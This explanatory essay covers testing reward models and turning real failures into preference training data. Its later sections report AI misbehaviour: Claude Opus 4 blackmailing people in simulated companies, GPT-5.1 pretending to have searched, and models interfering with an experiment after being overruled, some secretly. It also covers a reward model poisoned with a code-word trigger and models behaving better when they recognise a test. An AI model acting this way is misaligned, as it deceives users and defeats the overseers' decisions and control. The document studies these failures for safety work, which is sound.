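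A good score on new data may also owe little to preference training, because the pretrained model might already favour the better answers. Clymer and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call differential elicitation:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the reward model's accuracy on the new data. Z is the pretrained model's accuracy when it picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability. T is the accuracy after training on the new data, which estimates how well the model could do.

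Suppose a reward model trained on four of the medical contrasts scores 80% on the fifth, bluffing. If the pretrained model scores 74% and a model trained on bluffing scores 96%, the differential elicitation is (80 − 74)/96, or about 6%. The maximum would be (96 − 74)/96, or about 23%. Training on the other four contrasts has therefore achieved just over a quarter of the possible improvement, so the 80% score alone makes the generalisation look much better than it is.

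Clymer and colleagues chose 15 of the hardest shifts as a benchmark. A standard fine-tuning method averaged 94% accuracy in-distribution, but its differential elicitation was only 4% out of a possible 48% or so. They picked shifts on which this method did badly, so 4% is not typical, but it shows that high in-distribution accuracy doesn't guarantee that a preference will generalise.

Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.90 with that of the 30-billion-parameter model. A developer could therefore save money by trying many splits on a small model first, although these models are old and nobody knows whether the correlation holds over larger differences in size.

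### How much information 10,000 pairs contain

The developer can train five reward models, holding out a different 40 questions each time, and test each pair on the model that did not train on its question. If the models rank 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs correctly, their accuracy is 90%. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points.

The pairs are not independent, because a model that misjudges one pair about ibuprofen is more likely to misjudge the others. The design effect measures how much this clustering inflates the variance:

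design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per question and ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. If ρ is 0, getting one pair right gives no information about the others. If ρ is 1, the model gets either all the pairs on a question right or all of them wrong.

With 50 pairs per question and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 10,000 pairs therefore carry as much information as 10,000/10.8, or about 926, independent ones. The standard error is about 1 point, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. (The five models also share much of their training data, which this formula ignores.)

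| Test set | Pairs | Equivalent independent pairs | Standard error at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 50 pairs each | 10,000 | 926 | 1.0 points |
| 200 questions, 100 pairs each | 20,000 | 962 | 1.0 points |
| 400 questions, 50 pairs each | 20,000 | 1,852 | 0.7 points |
| 40 questions, 50 pairs each | 2,000 | 185 | 2.2 points |
| 200 questions, 1 pair each | 200 | 200 | 2.1 points |

Doubling the number of questions doubles the information, whereas twice as many wordings add almost none. One pair for each of 200 questions gives slightly more information than 2,000 pairs about 40 questions.

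A developer can estimate the standard error without assuming a correlation of 0.2. They can calculate the accuracy for each of the 200 questions and divide the standard deviation of those accuracies by √200. In this example the standard deviation would be about 14 points, which again gives a standard error of 1 point.

Pairs are also clustered by contrast, so the catalogue's five contrasts provide only five observations of how well a preference carries over to a new contrast, however many pairs there are. It is better to report all five results than to average them, because four scores of 95% and one of 40% would average 84%, which hides the low score.

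None of this corrects for distribution shift. The design effect shows how precisely a developer has measured accuracy on questions like those in the test. Testing on a million medical questions would shrink the standard error almost to zero, but it would not show how accurate the reward model is on questions about tenancy law.

### Rewriting the test pairs

Developers can reuse existing test pairs by rewriting them in ways that should not change the correct ranking. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to the pairs in RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models on them. The rewrites included paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, putting quotation marks around the text and shortening variable names in code.

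In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution put its final answer in a box and the incorrect one put it under a heading, so a reward model could tell them apart by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats in one rewrite, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Among the seven reward models that give a numerical score, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 rewrites.

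Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. On difficult chat pairs, rewriting reduced this model's accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for a standard model. The drop was smaller partly because accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the rewritten pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety pairs, the penalty lowered accuracy even on the rewritten pairs.

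A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank responses the same way however the prompt was worded, so a stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. *RMGAP* therefore measures accuracy and stability separately. Each of its 1,097 instances has four responses in different styles, and three equivalent prompts for each style. Best-of-4 accuracy is how often a reward model ranks the right response first. Consistency is how often it ranks all four responses in the same order for all three prompts.

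Two of the 24 models tested had almost the same best-of-4 accuracy, 49.2% and 49.3%, but very different consistency. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores each response was consistent 58% of the time, while a 235-billion-parameter language model that ranked all four responses at once was consistent only 16% of the time. Two policies trained with DPO were consistent 56% and 59% of the time, but their best-of-4 accuracy was only about 30%, where guessing would give 25%. Language models generated all the prompts and responses, so the results may differ for requests written by people.

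*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the most damaging rewrites. The researchers started with pairs of responses that a reward model ranked correctly and found the words that most affected its scores. GPT-4o then replaced those words with others of similar meaning, repeating the process until the ranking reversed. In another test, they added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also studied a reward model deliberately trained on poisoned data, in which a single code word in the prompt could reverse the ranking.

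To detect these reversals, they trained classifiers to distinguish altered pairs from the originals. Some classifiers used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. On paraphrases of Anthropic's harmlessness data, these classifiers were right 92% to 95% of the time across four reward models. Classifiers that used the raw internal states were right only 51% to 56% of the time, close to guessing.

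Repairing the rankings was harder. On the same data, a learned correction to the scores restored the right order in 81% to 100% of pairs with added phrases, but in only 21% to 65% of paraphrased pairs. The study also includes only successful reversals, so it doesn't show how common they are. The added warnings aren't entirely neutral either, because a warning that an answer may be misleading gives readers some reason to trust it less. For a developer, such a search is mainly useful for suggesting probes. If replacing "I'm unsure" with "I can't tell" reverses one ranking, the same change is worth trying throughout the catalogue.

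### When accurate reward models train poor policies

All the tests so far measure the reward model, but the developer cares about the policy. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to see how well tests of the reward model predict the policy's performance. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

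Scores on the new benchmark predicted performance in best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on several tasks, and the correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. The table shows five of the reward models.

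| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same family, less accurate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Same family, trained on different prompts from the policy | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Different model family | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Benchmark scores separated the very bad reward model from the decent ones, but did not help in choosing among the decent ones. Nine reward models from the policy's own family, with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score hardly improved the policy. It also did best at best-of-16 sampling, so that test, which takes less compute, would not have revealed the problem. Malik and colleagues advise developers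 to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model family, instead of using the reward model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their judgements, with similar benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily during training with both models, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model gained reward largely by writing longer answers, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

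Some newer benchmarks may better predict how well policies perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports a closer match between accuracy and policy performance for its own benchmark. In both cases the benchmark's makers evaluated it themselves, and the match may be close partly because the benchmark and the final tasks cover similar material. If so, the maker of a medical catalogue would have a reason to build a medical test.

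Accuracy on pairs can mislead partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some errors do a policy no harm during training, and some even help. Adjusting accuracy for how harmful each error was usually improved its correlation with the trained policy's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the difference between two scores. A reward model that always scores the honest answer 0.01 above the bluff is 100% accurate, but with a drift penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the honest answer over the bluff by only e^0.02, or about 1.02. The test pairs usually contain other models' responses, but the reward model's effect on training depends on how it scores the policy's own.

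### A small training run

The developer therefore has to train a policy and examine its behaviour. For the medical catalogue, a trial could work like this:

1. Train a small policy, from the same family as the intended one, on 160 of the questions, and save copies at regular intervals.
2. Have each copy answer the other 40 questions, along with questions about tenancy law and arithmetic, and carry out some tasks with medication records.
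3. Ask people with the relevant knowledge to judge the results, or use a separate model and check a sample of its judgements by hand.
4. Count changes that nobody intended, such as longer answers, more refusals or a favourite opening phrase.
5. Compare the results with those of the starting policy and of a policy given the same amount of ordinary training.

The reward model can't be used to score the trial, because it would give high scores to the errors that the trial is meant to find. The trial must also run long enough for those errors to appear, since Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that a short run can make the wrong reward model look better. Results from several checkpoints show whether behaviour is still improving or has begun to get worse.

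Like 50 pairs about ibuprofen, 50 answers to one tenancy question are not independent, so the same statistics apply. It is better to collect one or two answers to each of many questions.

### Tests that stop working

A developer who changes a reward model in response to a test result has begun to train on the test, even if none of its pairs enter the training data. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 85%, on 40 held-out questions with 50 pairs each. The standard error of each score is about 2.6 points. If the versions' chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 90% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Real versions share many of their errors, so the inflation will usually be smaller.

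Reward models can also overfit to a public benchmark when many developers use it to guide their choices. Wu and colleagues suspect that recent gains on RewardBench are partly due to overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old version.

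A developer can use one set of questions to choose between versions of a reward model and leave another unused until the choice is final. If the second set reveals a failure and the developer adds that contrast to the catalogue, testing the repair requires new questions and a different unseen contrast. Overlap with other tests also matters, because shared questions alone could make a reward model's benchmark score match a policy's score. Malik and colleagues therefore checked their prompts against 20 common evaluations of finished models.

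A policy may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4 apparently did in the blackmail experiment. Synthetic prompts may be easy to recognise if they all state the relevant facts in two tidy sentences. A developer can write a tidy and a messy version of each prompt, giving the messy one the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details of a real message, and compare the policy's behaviour on the two. A difference is a warning sign, although the messy version may just be harder. If there is no difference, the policy might still have recognised both as tests, which is one reason to include prompts from real use.

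## Collecting preference pairs from real failures

A real failure is a bad response that the policy gave in actual use or in a trial that closely resembles it. A developer who lets patients try the medical assistant will see mistakes that nobody thought to put in the catalogue, and can turn them into preference pairs.

The rejected responses in a catalogue are usually not real failures. A bluff that a language model writes at a developer's request shows what the fault looks like, but the policy may never bluff in that way. Adversarial search, an automated search for cases where a model goes wrong, proves that a weakness exists, but ordinary use may never expose it. A real failure comes from the policy itself, in a situation that somebody was actually in, so it adds coverage where the policy operates.

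### One failure, step by step

Suppose a man tells the assistant in his first message that he takes lisinopril and a water tablet for his blood pressure. They discuss his sleep and his bad back. In his sixth message he asks what he can take for the pain tonight, and the assistant replies that ibuprofen is safe for him. He answers that, according to the leaflet, he should check first because of his tablets. He is right to object, because ibuprofen taken with those two medicines can damage the kidneys.

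The developer can turn this conversation into training data in seven steps:

1. Find the failure. Here the man's objection points to it. Elsewhere a reviewer or an automated grader may have to.
2. Keep the full context, meaning the assistant's instructions and every message up to the sixth. Without the first message, ibuprofen would be a reasonable suggestion and the label could be wrong. The man's objection stays out of the prompt because the assistant had not seen it when it answered.
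3. Resample from the current policy. It answers the sixth message 20 times, say, and calls ibuprofen safe in seven of the answers.
4. Obtain a better response. A pharmacist looks for a good answer among the other 13, and corrects one if none is good enough.
5. Label the pair. The pharmacist reads the whole conversation, confirms which response is better and notes why.
6. Group it with similar failures, in this case those in which the assistant overlooked something the patient had said earlier.
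7. Hold some groups out of training, so that they can test the result.

When the chosen response is one of the policy's own answers, the same model wrote both responses under the same instructions, so the reward model can't use the writer's style to tell which one was chosen. A correction by the pharmacist weakens this protection because its style can differ from the policy's.

Seven bad answers and 13 good ones would make 91 pairs, but they all concern one conversation, so they would add little more information than two or three pairs. If none of the 20 answers had been bad, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit), so 20 good answers wouldn't show that the fault has gone.

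As with the tenancy questions, the developer can choose the repair by scoring the answers with the reward model.

| Current policy | Reward model prefers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Still bluffs | The bluff | Add the pair to the reward model's training data |
| Still bluffs | The honest answer | Add similar prompts to reinforcement learning |
| No bluff found | The bluff | Add the pair, since more training could bring the bluff back |
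| No bluff found | The honest answer | Keep the conversation as a test |

### Fresh comparisons in rounds

In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used an early, related procedure that did not look specifically for failures. They had people compare an assistant's answers, retrained on the comparisons, and collected new comparisons of the updated model's answers. Each round could therefore include mistakes introduced by the previous round of training. The drawback is that people spend much of their time choosing between two acceptable answers.

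*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method intended to get more out of each expert judgement. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes detailed feedback in place of a human expert, and a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses that feedback when it scores the policy's work during training. A developer could use a pharmacist's notes from step 5 in a similar way.

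### Pairs from users' complaints

Users point out many failures without being asked. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, looked for them in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4 to check 148,715 conversations against a list of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request to revise the answer, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of them, about 9%.

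GPT-4 then summarised what each user had wanted. In one version of the dataset, with 20,281 pairs, the rejected response was the reply the user had complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen response with the summary in its instructions. In a second version, the model to be trained wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without. The prompts averaged 929 tokens, compared with 159 in UltraFeedback, because they included the earlier conversation.

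Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the chosen responses and then applied DPO, so they did not train a separate reward model. For comparison, they had the same writers produce pairs for UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives each model's win rate against a baseline on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions.

| Model | Before | Complaints, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers | Complaints, GPT-4 answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 answers |
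|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 15.4% | 30.1% | 28.7% | 32.4% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 2 | 24.9% | 36.1% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 27.6% |

Pairs built from complaints did better in all six comparisons, but by less than two points in five of them, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the users having complained. Only Qwen learned better from its own answers than from GPT-4's. The "own answers" version also doesn't fully follow the procedure above, because the rejected response was written without the summary and nobody checked that it repeated the original mistake.

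The test on real complaints was closer to the purpose. Shi and colleagues held out users as well as conversations, sorted the requests into 70 clusters and kept 540 typical cases. Llama trained on the GPT-4 version of the complaint data beat Llama trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of these cases and lost in 38.8%. Choosing typical cases keeps one person's odd tastes out of the test but also removes unusual failures, which may be the most serious.

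### Are complaints too noisy?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint. They fine-tuned small models on these answers, without preference pairs. With WildChat data, a Mistral model trained on the answers written with the complaint scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a set of short hand-written questions, while one trained on the answers written without it scored 5.8. On WildBench, which has longer questions from real users, the first model scored far worse than the second, 31.8 against 51.7.

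A complaint may contain a new request instead of a correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe was not a failure, and a pair that marks it as worse would teach the model to guess that users want vegan food. They had a model judge whether each of a set of real complaints would apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it found that only 47.9% would. A human checker marked 86% of a sample of these judgments as correct.

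Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless argue that complaints are more useful than earlier results suggest, and blame the judges for the difference. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors removed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. For cases where only the version with feedback had removed the error, they asked a stronger model which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of the small model's cases but only 54.6% of the large model's.

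With real complaints, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. When only the version with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are less reliable than those for planted errors, because a model decided whether each problem was fixed, and human annotators agreed with it closely on planted errors but only weakly on real complaints.

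The finding matters most at the labelling step. In another test on planted errors, the large model acted as judge and was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% on errors it could fix only with feedback. A developer who leaves labelling to a model is therefore likely to get the worst labels on the failures where users' feedback helped most. Showing the judge the user's complaint should help. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to prefer the response written to suit the user until they gave it a summary of what the user wanted.

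Filtering raises the same difficulty. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers based on users' follow-up messages and used the pairs for DPO. Without filtering, the gain averaged about 3 points over two kinds of test. It rose to about 21 when a reward model screened the pairs and removed, among others, any rewrite that scored below the original. This filtering worked well for training a policy, but it would be a poor way to repair the reward model itself, because it removes corrections that the reward model wrongly scores below the original.

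Jin and colleagues also found that pairs from 1,268 users trained a better policy than the same number of pairs from ten users. The medical developer likewise has reason to prefer one failure from each of 100 patients over 100 failures from a few who complain often.

### Conversations that still elicit the failure

OpenAI's midtraining study included a production evaluation that uses past failures to test for deception. The researchers selected de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which a model reliably deceived the user when it regenerated the last reply. A new model then writes its own last reply to each conversation, and a second model checks the new model's reasoning for signs of deception. This covers the first three steps of the procedure. A developer could then add better responses and labels, but any conversation used for training would no longer be a fair test.

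OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that improving a model on evaluations built from observed failures led to safer behaviour in production, but gives no figures.

A collection of past failures is a poor guide to how often a new model will fail. A policy can improve on every old failure while new ones appear elsewhere. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had models awaiting release write new replies both to OpenAI's sets of prompts that had caused trouble before and to a uniform sample of recent conversations. The rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The uniform sample correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the past failures predicted seven, about what chance would give.

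Developers can also use the uniform sample to find failures before users encounter them. Williams and colleagues say that an audit of simulated replies would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. However, their forecast for the same fault in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not match the production environment closely enough.

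### Searching for the reward model's errors

Automated search can find a reward model's failures without users. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to find its own mistakes. To find good answers that it scores too low, they generate text with a policy trained on the correct preferences. At each step, the search picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that keeps the reward low and the text coherent. To find bad answers that it scores too high, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences and pick tokens that keep the reward high.

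The search succeeds if the new good answer scores below the original bad one, or the new bad answer scores above the original good one. For the ibuprofen question, it might find a bluff full of reassuring detail that scores above the catalogue's honest answer. Pathmanathan and Huang add the corrected pairs to the original data and retrain. They search from only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these influence the reward model most.

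Retraining made reward models more robust, on average, to padded responses and to repeated, capitalised or misspelled harmful words, and it preserved accuracy on unaltered pairs. But the labels can be wrong, because the method assumes that whatever the well-trained policy writes is good, even while the search steers it towards responses with low scores, which are sometimes deserved. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding a round of human labelling, which their budget did not allow.

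These pairs may show how the policy will fail after more training, because reinforcement learning also moves a policy towards bad answers that the reward model scores highly. They don't show how often the policy fails today.

### Bluffs that earn thanks

A patient who believes a bluff has no reason to complain about it. Suppose patients object to 5% of bluffs, because most can't recognise them, and to 10% of honest answers, because they wanted a plain yes. A reward that penalises complaints would then favour bluffing. Rewarding praise is no safer. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for going along with harmful requests, and in both their datasets the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

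OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

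OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, but it did not isolate their effect. The standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

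OpenAI had earlier blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

User ratings can still help to find failures. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it can be used to pick conversations for the pharmacist to review. The danger is in using it as the label for which answer is better. The pharmacist also needs a random sample of conversations, including those that ended in thanks, to catch bluffs that nobody noticed. This is expensive, and even a pharmacist will miss some bluffs.

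### Old, private and rare failures

Collected failures become less useful as the policy changes. Today's model may never give a reply that last year's model wrote, and a pair containing that reply gives the reward model little information about today's policy. The conversation before the reply stays useful for longer. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both its own users' conversations and those from the time of GPT-5.2. Even for the most affected kind of misbehaviour, the choice of conversations changed the measured rate by a factor of only about 2.5. This supports keeping old conversations and resampling the replies, at least until a new ability changes what people ask for.

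For an assistant that uses tools, the context includes the data those tools act on as well as the messages. To resample a decision about a medication record, the developer needs the record as it stood when the decision was made, and can't let an untested policy edit the live one. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in coding tasks. They showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the model imitating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

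Privacy limits what a developer can keep. For their work on ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed it, removed identifying details, and left out temporary chats and business customers. They also left out conversations with attached files for technical reasons, so a sample like theirs would miss the medical assistant's failures on scanned letters. Removing identifying details can also remove the patient's age or rare illness, and the right answer may depend on these.

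Severe failures are often too rare to supply many pairs. In the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 13 times. A fault that occurs once in ten million would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers also should not wait for a dozen patients to be harmed before training against the cause.

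### Choosing the catalogue's contents

A synthetic catalogue is therefore the better source for rare and dangerous faults, for products without users and for situations whose records the developer can't keep. It can also supply counterexamples. If the chosen response in every pair from real use adds a warning that the policy omitted, the policy may learn to warn everybody. A catalogue can include a similar patient for whom ibuprofen is fine, with the answer that has no warning as the chosen response.

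Real failures can then determine what goes into the catalogue. Suppose the pharmacist reviews 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 60 failures. In 25 the assistant overlooked something the patient had said earlier, in 15 it hedged about a simple fact, in 12 it bluffed, and the other eight were all different. The original catalogue covers only the bluffs well. All its prompts are single questions, so none can test whether the assistant remembers an earlier message.

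The developer could add a sixth contrast, between an answer that uses what the patient said earlier and one that ignores it. The new prompts should keep the structure of the failures but change the details, much as Anthropic has written synthetic scenarios modelled on tests its models failed. For example, a prompt might mention a penicillin allergy early and ask about a sore throat five messages later. The developer shouldn't decide how many pairs to include for each kind of failure by its frequency alone, because one dangerous bluff matters more than several needless hedges.

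If the policy fails on the new prompts when sampled without special instructions, those failures can serve as the rejected responses, which gives the catalogue natural mistakes instead of invented ones. If the policy handles a prompt correctly every time, the failure depends on something the synthetic version left out, such as the length of the conversation or the patient's spelling. The developer can keep the original 60 conversations out of training and use them to test whether training on pairs modelled on them has any effect on the real failures.

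## Whether training on a known failure fixes more than that failure

Suppose the developer adds the sixth contrast, and the assistant stops overlooking penicillin allergies that patients mentioned earlier. Training may have removed the cause of the failure by teaching the assistant to keep track of what patients say, or it may have suppressed one symptom by teaching it only to look for an allergy before naming a drug. Testing the assistant on more conversations about allergies won't show which has happened.

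The developer can test this by keeping a different failure with the same suspected cause out of training and checking whether it also improves. For example, if the suspected cause is that the assistant loses track of early messages, it should also miss that a patient is breastfeeding or asked for answers in Spanish. A failure with another cause, such as hedging about simple facts, serves as a control.

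| What training did | Overlooked allergies | Other overlooked details | Hedging about simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed the symptom | Fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Removed the shared cause | Fewer | Fewer | Unchanged |
| Made the assistant more cautious | Fewer | Fewer or unchanged | More |

Suppressing a symptom can leave the developer worse off, because they can no longer tell from the allergy conversations that the assistant is losing track of other things.

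### Safety training that was almost all chat

Anthropic faced this problem after Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in simulated companies. The blackmail appeared in honeypot tests, invented scenarios where a model can protect itself or advance its goal by doing harm. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap.

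Researchers concluded that the misbehaviour was largely due to a gap in Claude's safety data, nearly all of which had been chat without tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AI characters do in such stories. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypot scenarios.

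Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down run of the safety training on a smaller model lowered the rate slightly before it levelled off. If safety training had been rewarding harm, the rate should have risen. The evidence for ruling out the other training as the cause is weaker, because Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness. A remedy's success also doesn't prove that its absence caused the problem. A gap in the data is the most plausible of the three causes, but the experiments don't establish it.

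### Ten thousand scenarios like the test

The team began by training on scenarios much like the honeypots. They had Claude generate the scenarios and respond to them, used a model to remove responses that did harm, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining responses. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

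| Supervised fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

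Every example in the second row showed the right decision in a situation very similar to the test, yet most of the misbehaviour remained. The team also tried choosing responses by their scores from Anthropic's preference model (its name for a reward model), and this worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated on good behaviour in this setting. If so, a developer who uses an existing reward model to choose the better responses for a new setting may carry the model's errors in judging that setting into the new data.

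To get the responses in the third row, the team added an instruction while the model was writing and deleted it before training. The best instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. Responses written without it also refused to do harm, but they were less likely to discuss why. (The reasons were in the text that a user would see, since the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.)

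In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant has no tools. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, says the decision belongs with several teams at the company, and suggests ways to respond faster without weakening oversight.

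To write each of these conversations, Claude drafted a prompt, revised it, answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution (the document that describes how Claude should behave), and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section available. Without the prompt revision, misbehaviour rose only to 2%, within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting, it rose to 19%, close to the rate with no added training. Almost all the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the answers, not the choice of questions.

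The model trained on advice also had the lowest overall misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of conduct. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not improve the results of that assessment, so by the test in the opening table, that training appears to have suppressed a symptom.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which also passes the test. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the two models differ in many ways.

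### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that follow it, an approach close to model spec midtraining. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. Adding about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in hard conversations reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though any stories about kind AI systems might have worked just as well.

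The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, the models still answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks, so they had not fully taken on the character the documents described.

Another experiment started with reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The team left the user's message unchanged but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the task never required. Mixing these environments with the originals produced a small but significant increase in how fast the model improved on the honeypots. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

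### New failures after the repair

Claude models released since then don't blackmail people in the original test, but researchers have found other failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put agents in a fictional AI laboratory where they had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models always told the team what they had done, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers searched for scenarios that produce failures and tuned this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are not a ranking of the models or an estimate of how often this happens in use.

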